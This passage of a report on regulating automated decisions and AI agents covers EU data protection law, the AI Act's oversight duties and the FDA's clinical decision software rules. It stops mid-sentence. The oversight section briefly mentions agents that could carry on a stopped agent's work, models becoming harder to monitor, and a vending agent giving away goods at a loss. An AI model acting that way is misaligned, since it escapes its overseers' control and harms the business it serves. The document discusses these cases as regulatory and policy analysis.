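The AEPD has the most detailed list of what to look for. Applied to the underwriter in version A, it covers:

- authority to change the outcome
- training in what the score can and can't show
- freedom from pressure, such as a sales target that depends on following the system
- care in reviewing, including resistance to automation bias
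- the information, tools and time to assess each case

The information should include relevant facts that the automated system didn't consider. An underwriter who sees only the score would fail this test, even with an hour to review each loan. The list sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement, so a bank has to justify whatever levels it chooses. It would find it very hard to defend giving the employee 18 seconds per loan.

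According to an article published by Chambers, a guide to the legal profession, the ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions with fewer safeguards than the law required. The employers didn't realise that the rules applied to them.

These tests mostly concern the conditions of review, so an underwriter can meet all of them and still follow bad advice, as experienced radiologists sometimes did.

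### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The most important case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that makes no loans itself. SCHUFA calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her.

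OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

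Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 can cover the refusal of credit, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars. The dispute was about whether a score could be a "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. To assess the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, as the law firm TLT reports. The CJEU concluded that a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

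The court also wanted to close a gap. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have the duty but not the information. OQ could then ask both companies and still not learn why she had been refused. Under the judgment, the agency must also comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the agency must comply even if nobody invokes it.

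SCHUFA's argument had some merit, because the same score can lead to opposite results. An applicant with a 6% probability of default gets a loan from a bank that refuses people above 8%, but not from one that refuses people above 5%. An agency's legal duties now depend partly on how its customers use the score, and the agency may not be able to see that. But accepting SCHUFA's argument would let two companies split a decision so that neither was accountable for it.

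The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a bank could easily measure the wrong thing. Suppose underwriters handle 1,000 applications. The score is above the 8% cut-off for 200 of them, and the underwriters refuse 196 of those. They also refuse 160 of the other 800 for reasons of their own.

agreement with the score overall = (196 + 640) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 84%

refusals after a bad score = 196 ÷ 200 = 98%

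The first figure suggests that the underwriters often use their own judgement. The second shows that they refuse almost everyone with a bad score, which is the pattern the CJEU was concerned with. This doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, since careful underwriters might have refused the same people without it. The bank could check by having them assess some files before they see the score. If they would have refused only 120 of the 200 unaided, the score is probably deciding many of the rest.

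### What the applicant can find out

When Article 22 applies, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU established how much that covers in a second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. The company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which explained almost nothing about her own score.

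An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get far more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

The CJEU requires the company to explain, concisely and clearly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. A complex formula on its own would not meet this requirement, because most people couldn't use it. The explanation is meant to let people understand the decision and challenge it, according to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

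The court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's probability of default at 9.2%, the cut-off is 8%, and each extra $100 of monthly income would lower the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points. The bank could explain that about $400 more a month would have brought the applicant to the cut-off, with everything else unchanged.

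A company that wants to withhold the information as a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains.

This duty is harder to meet in version B, because the agent might ask for another document next time and reach a different income figure. A plausible account that the agent makes up afterwards also wouldn't meet the requirement to explain what was "actually applied". The AEPD recommends that companies keep what they would need to repeat a decision, including the inputs, the data passed between steps and the settings that control randomness. A bank that started keeping these records only after the first complaint would have none to show the person who complained.

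### Which of the agent's steps is the decision

Suppose the bank in the example lends in Germany. Version A normally falls outside Article 22 if the underwriter meets the tests for meaningful involvement. If an outside agency supplies the score and that score nearly always determines refusals, the agency may be making its own decision, as SCHUFA was. If the score comes from the bank's own model, there is no gap in legal protection between two companies, so a court would probably focus on what the underwriter does.

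Version B falls within Article 22. The agent formally decides at step 4, when it approves or refuses the loan, but an earlier step may already have settled the outcome. At step 2, the agent might close a file because a payslip hasn't arrived, leaving the applicant with no loan and no formal refusal. At step 3, it might leave out freelance income, which raises the estimate from 6% to 11%. Step 4 then only compares 11% with the cut-off, so a reviewer who checks only that comparison will find nothing wrong.

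Later steps can also affect the borrower. If the agent chooses the interest rate in the contract at step 5, it could set a rate two percentage points higher, which on $20,000 costs the borrower about $400 more in the first year. Paying out at step 6 usually carries out what the agent has already decided. Reading the statements at step 1 isn't a decision about the applicant, although other parts of the GDPR limit how much the agent may read.

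The CJEU's two credit cases concerned scores, and it is still uncertain how courts will treat a chain of steps. One sensible approach, consistent with SCHUFA, is to look for any step where a different result would have changed the outcome and no person reconsidered that result afterwards. A single application may contain several such steps.

The same approach creates a problem for systems like TD's, where an agent calculates the income and writes a memo for an underwriter. If the underwriter reads only the memo and follows it almost every time, the memo plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. The bank would be safer if the underwriter had access to the payslips and time to read them. Hiring a supplier wouldn't remove the bank's responsibility, because a supplier that runs an agent on the bank's instructions generally acts on the bank's behalf, whereas SCHUFA produced scores as its own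 business.

A bank might instead have a person approve the agent's plan in advance. Suppose a credit manager approves the instruction "refuse anyone above 8%" in January, and the agent refuses an applicant in March. The refusal is still solely automated, because the manager approved a policy without considering this applicant. Baum and colleagues propose that people write an agent's rules beforehand, which might produce a better agent but wouldn't take the bank outside Article 22.

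The answer is less obvious if the agent presents a separate plan for each applicant. An employee who approves "collect the statements, obtain the score, then apply the cut-off" knows who the applicant is but not what the agent will find, so there is no result to assess yet. If the agent stops after step 3 and proposes a refusal, with the score and the documents attached, the employee's approval can count as human involvement, even if the button is the same, because the employee now has a result to assess.

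If underwriters review only one refusal in ten before it goes out, the other nine are still solely automated decisions. Review after an applicant complains is one of the safeguards the law requires, but it doesn't change how the bank made the original decision.

### Britain, California, Colorado and a proposal in Brussels

The UK has kept the category of solely automated decisions but dropped most of the prohibition on them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* also notes. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A company may generally make such decisions if it informs people about them and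 lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tight limits remain for sensitive data, so the union dues on a bank statement are still a problem for version B.

The change moves human work from before the decision to after it. Suppose the agent refuses 60 of the 200 applications it handles each hour. If an underwriter spends ten minutes on each refusal before it goes out, the bank needs ten underwriters. If underwriters review only contested refusals, three of the 60 applicants (5%) contest, and each review takes half an hour, the bank needs one or two. That saving is the main argument for the British approach. The argument against it is that the other 57 applicants get no review, and some may not realise that the agent made a mistake.

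California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including lending, have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Approving an agent's plan in advance would not count, because there would be no output to review. An earlier draft also covered technology that played a key part in a person's decision, which might have included scores like SCHUFA's, but the agency removed that provision.

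The Californian test has a limited effect on banks because the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes most of what a consumer gives a bank in a loan application.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, so it could apply even when a person had the final say. The legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act in May with a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences such a decision, which could include a score that an underwriter relies on. Colorado therefore doesn't distinguish between versions A and B the way California does.

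In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would remove the main obstacle to version B. For now, the existing Article 22 still applies.

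| Rules | What brings a loan decision within them | Version A, with real review | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | No meaningful human involvement | Usually outside, but an outside agency's score may be a decision itself | Inside, and the bank needs an exception |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Outside, though heavy reliance on the score counts against the bank | Inside, and generally allowed with safeguards |
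| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a person | Outside | Meets the test, but most bank loan data is exempt |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Technology materially influences the decision | Probably inside | Inside |

### What data protection authorities expect of agents

The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a choice by the organisation that uses it. The organisation has to document that choice and justify it with evidence for each use. The authority also lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors as a separate threat, so a bank can't make an underwriter responsible for everything its agent does.

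Some of its advice applies whether or not there is an Article 22 decision. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. It also suggests a checkpoint when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. In version B, these checks would cover the messages at step 2 and the payout at step 6, but not the decision at step 4.

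The guide also adapts a "rule of 2" from computer security, under which an agent should have human supervision if it handles material from untrusted sources, has access to sensitive information and can act automatically. Version B does all three, because it reads documents that applicants send, opens bank accounts and pays out money. The bank could keep the first two capabilities if a person supervised every action with an effect inside or outside the organisation. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum aimed at security.

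An agent that remembers earlier customers may handle new ones more efficiently, but it could also reveal one person's data to another or let an old case influence a new decision. The AEPD suggests separating memory by purpose and, where necessary, by case. This would also make the bank's refusals easier to explain, because the applicant's file would contain everything the agent had used.

The ICO, the UK regulator, is still gathering evidence. In a January 2026 report, it noted that organisations may build automated decisions into agents as they try to automate more complex tasks quickly. It doubted that members of the public could fix problems with agents themselves, and said suppliers are responsible for providing systems suited to their customers. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO accepts in the report that the accuracy an agent needs may depend on the risk of harm.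 For example, a small error that may be tolerable in a summary of someone's spending may not be tolerable in the income figure for a loan.

On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments of agents, with the reported cases including the Hugging Face break-in. These enquiries do not establish that anyone broke the law. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

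The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, a 37-page document that describes how it currently interprets the law on agents. The document creates no binding rules, but responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The document contains 30 requests for evidence, five of them about automated decisions. In one, the ICO asks how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. In version B, such a log would have to show that the agent left out the freelance income at step 3, because the refusal at step 4 would look correct. The ICO also asks about summaries that show what an agent did and whose data it used, and about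 records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The call closed on November 20. A week earlier, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A British bank that deploys version B before the guidance appears will have to identify the decisive steps itself and keep records to defend its choice.

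## The EU AI Act: classification by purpose, with human oversight as a duty

An underwriter who properly reviews each file can take version A of the loan outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but that review doesn't change how the EU's AI Act classifies the scoring model. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" AI systems. It usually classifies a system as high-risk based on the purpose its maker intends, so a model whose scores a person reads and an agent that lends by itself belong to the same class. Human oversight is one of the duties for that class.

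### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system whose use isn't listed can't be high-risk under Article 6(2), however much it does on its own.

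The Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which covers machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers kept that wording when they amended the Act in July 2026. Because the level of autonomy can vary, both the scoring model in version A and the agent in version B fit the definition. A points table that bank staff wrote by hand may not, because it infers nothing.

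The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, sets the system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a software company advertises an agent for "any office task", the European Commission would treat lending as one of the agent's purposes unless the company consistently excluded it, especially if the agent was clearly capable of it. Banning credit decisions in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's sales demonstration showed the agent approving loans. If a bank uses an agent sold for something harmless to work on loan applications, the bank takes on the provider's duties.

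This approach leaves some powerful agents out of the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues describe accounting agents that read invoices, match them with orders and trigger payments. Such an agent becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Under the OCC's framework, by contrast, the power to start transactions counts towards an agent's risk. Unlike that framework, the AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a payment to the wrong supplier mostly harms the company that sent it.

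### What the credit entry covers

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishing their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The draft guidelines define creditworthiness as someone's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and they count a number, a rank or a label as a score. The model in version A would therefore be covered even if it returned "amber" instead of 6%.

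The draft excludes systems that assess only companies from the high-risk category, even when an owner personally backs the company's loan. It also excludes systems that only value a house offered as security, only monitor loans for signs of trouble after the bank has lent, or only set interest rates. But a system that assesses the applicant and sets the rate in a single process, as version B might, is high-risk. The category covers systems for ordinary personal loans and mortgages, but not those used only for leisure or travel loans, which the Commission doesn't consider essential. Few banks would benefit from this exception, since a system intended for both kinds of loan is high-risk.

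The AI Act covers credit agencies even though other companies use their scores to make the decisions. An agency's scoring system is high-risk whether or not any particular lender relies on it. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the agency came under Article 22 of the GDPR because the lender relied heavily on its score.

### Four exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets four conditions for this exception, and meeting one is enough.

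| Exemption | Example in the draft guidelines | A lending equivalent | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Filing uploads as payslips or bank statements | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in finalised work | Pointing out that an underwriter's memo gives two different incomes | Proposing a substantially different decision |
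| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Comparing this month's refusals with last year's | Replacing a decision without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Showing an underwriter the bank's policy on freelancers | Evaluating this applicant or recommending an outcome |

A provider can argue that its system is safe only for one of the four listed reasons. The provider decides for itself whether one applies, but under the draft it must document its reasoning beforehand and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the claim and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

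The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, as long as the official must review the relevant information in the reports. A European equivalent of TD's mortgage agent would probably not qualify, because it calculates income, checks the bank's policy and looks for discrepancies, which amounts to evaluating the case. But even a plain summary that leaves out a year of freelance income can get an application rejected, as a bad score can. The exemption depends on the official going back to the originals, and the research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that busy people always will.

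### Why profiling rules out version A

A system that profiles people can't use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes estimating someone's probability of default. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement about them.

The model in version A is therefore high-risk even if the bank treats the score as one factor among twenty and the underwriter reads every page of the file. The exemptions are meant for systems that don't affect the substance of a decision, and a prediction about whether the applicant will repay is a large part of the substance of a lending decision.

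The same rule can apply to tools that evaluate staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a system detects departures from a company's past recruitment decisions, which would normally fit the third exemption, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A bank's tool could be exempt if it finds that refusals rose in May, but not if it rates each underwriter's character.

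### Approval buttons and chains of agents

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class simply by adding a person. Human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it "has no effect" on whether the system falls under Annex III. It matters only as evidence for an exemption, for instance to show that a task is preparatory. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), calls this one of the most significant clarifications in the draft. Adding an approval button to version B and relabelling it as decision support would therefore not take it out of the high-risk class, although the button might still help under Article 22 of the GDPR if the person pressing it had time to consider the decision.

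Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. Suppose a supplier gives each of the six steps in version B to a different agent. The agent that files the bank statements might qualify as a narrow procedural tool on its own. But the Commission would assess several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions. The filing agent then becomes part of a high-risk system.

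A component stays outside only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed anything into the decision. A payments agent that serves the whole bank, and pays out loans among other things, would have a good case for staying outside. The case would be weaker for an agent built as the last step in the lending process, even though it acts after the decision.

The draft doesn't settle how the rule on linked systems fits with the fraud exception. Under the exception, a tool that detects forged payslips stays outside the credit entry even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. But if the tool is one of several linked agents, its output may help determine a refusal, and the Commission would then seem to count it as part of the whole.

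The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines, so even the draft was more than three months late. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software supplier, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December 2026. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

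### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The proposal to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR is still pending, but another part of the same package has become law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules as follows:

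| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards help companies that don't want to interpret the law themselves. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated.

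A bank could therefore run version B in Germany today without meeting the high-risk duties. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, and some other parts of the AI Act already apply. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* mentions the ban on harmful manipulation and the transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people. When version B writes to an applicant about a missing payslip, the applicant should be able to tell that the message comes from an AI system.

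Under the Act's transitional rules, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A scoring model that a bank leaves unchanged could therefore stay exempt for years. An agent is less likely to stay exempt, because suppliers often replace the underlying AI model or add new tools.

### The duties on the maker and the user

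Articles 14 and 26 contain most of the oversight duties. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer (the organisation using the system) runs it. A bank that builds its own lending agent is both provider and deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must make it possible for the people overseeing a high-risk system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

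- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts "in a safe state"

These measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy affects how much oversight the lending system needs, but not whether it is high-risk. Version B should need more oversight than version A.

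Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Lawmakers did impose a similar requirement on systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They chose not to do so for credit, so a human on the loop can be enough. Version B could therefore satisfy Article 14 even if its refusals were solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

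The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. This duty covers both versions of the loan, so an applicant in version A would learn about the score even though an underwriter made the final decision.

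Lenders must also prepare a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using AI to assess people's credit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

### Testing the duties on version B

Interpreting a scoring model's output means knowing what 6% stands for and how far to trust it. Version B outputs a series of actions, so the provider would have to build a readable account of them, including which income the agent counted and which it ignored. A log of 40 tool calls per application might contain the same information, but at 200 applications an hour that would be 8,000 entries an hour, too many for anyone to read.

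The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so an overseer must be able to override the decision on a single doubtful loan. The observer in Feng and colleagues' five levels would not meet this requirement, because they have only an emergency switch for the whole system. An overseer also can't simply override a loan that the agent has already paid out. In practice, the duty pushes the provider towards holding payments and refusals for a while before they go out.

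Stopping the agent sounds easier than it is. If an average application takes half an hour from first document to payout, the number open at any moment is

200 applications per hour × 0.5 hours = 100

A stop button would freeze about 100 files at different stages. If the agent had sent a payment for one of them but not yet recorded it, it might send the payment again after staff restart it. The provider therefore has to design a specific safe state for a lending agent in advance, such as by making the agent finish or cancel any payment in progress before halting.

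The bank's own duties raise fewer difficulties. One exception is the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which is too short for the logs to explain many bad loans, because the bank's model predicts default over 12 months. An agent's records from January could be deleted by July, and the borrower might default in November. Article 26 also calls for a period suited to the system's purpose, so a careful bank would keep the logs longer.

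The other exception is for financial institutions, which meet the general duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Banks therefore don't need a second set of procedures, but if those rules contain little about agents, the AI Act won't add the missing requirements.

### Whether anyone can read and stop an agent

All of this assumes that a person can follow and interrupt what an agent does. The assumption is reasonable for a score, which stays on the screen until somebody uses it. An agent may take hundreds of steps faster than anyone can respond, without recording its reasons. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because agents that exchange messages, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did, might continue its work. Uuk cites a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new frontier models are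 becoming technically harder to monitor.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make the broader criticism in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company in the chain has a clear role. They consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

The paper's opening example is a vending business that Anthropic's Claude model ran in the company's office for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in the same office but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it also gave away a games console. An overseer could block the console giveaway. The discounts are harder to catch, because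 each one looks like an ordinary sale and the loss only shows up in the total. Article 14 lets people override an output, but this is of limited use when no single output is clearly wrong.

One reply is that Article 14 doesn't depend on someone watching every step. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market and, where technically feasible, can build them in. A cap on total discounts would have limited the vending losses even if nobody understood why the agent was so generous. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the AI model, so that the agent can't exceed them whatever the model produces. Such limits address much of the worry about stopping an agent, but less of the worry about understanding it. A payment cap doesn't help an applicant whom the agent refuses for a bad reason. To correct that refusal, somebody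 has to be able to find the reason, and Article 14 also requires effective oversight while the system is in use.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that lawmakers deliberately regulated systems by what they do and left the architecture open, rather than overlooking agents. They think the existing rules already address agents' risks in principle, and the Commission likewise considers the Act's definitions sufficient to cover agents. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

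Suppose a provider assesses version B in January and finds that it complies. The agent remembers past cases, and by June it refuses freelancers twice as often as in January. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. A provider that anticipated the change and set limits on it may be fine. But a provider that can't tell when or why the refusals rose can't show that the system in use is still the one it assessed in January.

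The two papers disagree less about agents themselves than about whether policy or the use of agents should change. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change their approach, while Nannini and colleagues would keep untraceable agents out of high-risk work. For lending, Nannini and colleagues' position seems stronger. A bank can limit an agent to a few tools, switch off its memory between applicants and make it apply stated criteria. If the bank won't do this, there is little reason to let the agent decide who gets credit. The case for changing policy is better for general-purpose agents, because users keep finding new purposes for them after the provider has finished its paperwork.

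Both papers are legal analyses, and neither tests an agent against Article 14. Two of the three critics work at The Future Society, a think tank that had already concluded that the planned standards would probably not fully address agents' risks. Until the standards on human oversight appear, neither side has an accepted way to measure whether an agent is "effectively overseen".

### Where autonomy does count

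The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many kinds of products. Most agents run on one. If version B does, the model's developer is responsible for the model under these rules, the lending agent's supplier is responsible for the agent as a high-risk system, and the bank has the deployer's duties.

The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model enters that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the European Commission designates it on other grounds. The Commission says a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive for designation. The maker of a designated model must manage its risks, including those from its ability to act autonomously and its use in agents.

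A model's maker is more likely to face extra duties the more the model can do unaided, but a lending agent built on that model is high-risk for the same reason a simple credit score is. The maker's duties may benefit the bank indirectly, since only the maker can change how the model was trained. But these duties concern large-scale harm, so a maker could meet them without checking how its model reads payslips.

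In dealing with agents, the Commission has been most active under the model rules. Uuk reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. The Commission still describes its thinking on agents themselves as "only preliminary". It has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security, and in November 2026 members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for their advice.

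## Medical software: exemption for advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that advises a clinician can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can check the basis for the advice. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk lending system stays high-risk even if a human reviewer is added.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, interprets this exemption. The exemption is valuable to software companies because a device maker may have to show the FDA that its product works before selling it and must report serious injuries afterwards.

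### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, when it added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't take in or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
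3. It supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the advice independently, and so not to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets each condition of the exemption. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, so exempt software can use it. A monitor that measures glucose all day produces a pattern, and software that analyses the pattern is a device. Software that advises patients or their families is also a device, however clearly it shows the basis for its advice.

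To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how it works and how they tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review its advice.

### Two lists of treatments

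Two of the FDA's examples describe nearly identical software, which uses a patient's diagnosis and background to search a database of clinical studies and then ranks approved treatments for a doctor to consider.

| What the doctor receives | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| The software's purpose and intended patients | Yes | Yes |
| The patient data it used | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
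| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the treatments' labels | Yes | No |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

An oncologist using the cancer list could notice that the study behind the top-ranked drug included few patients over 70, but a psychiatrist using the depression list would have no way to notice the same problem.

The maker of the depression software could probably gain the exemption by adding the missing material, without making the ranking more accurate. Danger doesn't explain the difference either, since chemotherapy is usually riskier than an antidepressant.

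### The January 2026 revision

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about the third criterion. If a program gave one specific answer, including a risk score for a disease, the FDA considered it to be directing the doctor instead of advising. A program that gave a medical equivalent of the 6% in version A of the loan was therefore a device, while one that gave a list of options could be exempt. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with arguably no basis in the statute.

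Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion under the revised guidance, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Faruq and Deoras of the FDA showed how a small change can bring such software back under the agency's oversight.

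| FDA doesn't intend to enforce | FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for back pain after an injury |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
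| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |

The new policy depends on a judgement the doctor may struggle to check. If software recommends one antibiotic as the only suitable one, the doctor doesn't see which others it ruled out. The FDA itself warned in 2022 that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose critically from a list.

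The law hasn't changed, so these products remain devices and the FDA could quickly start enforcing the rules again. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### Whether clinicians do check

The fourth criterion concerns what a company intends its software to let clinicians do. The FDA expects clinicians to have enough time and training to review the advice, and says some developers may need to test whether their design works for users. But a company doesn't have to show that clinicians review the advice once they have the product.

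Suppose an oncologist sees 12 patients a day and the software cites five studies for each. Reading every study for 15 minutes would take

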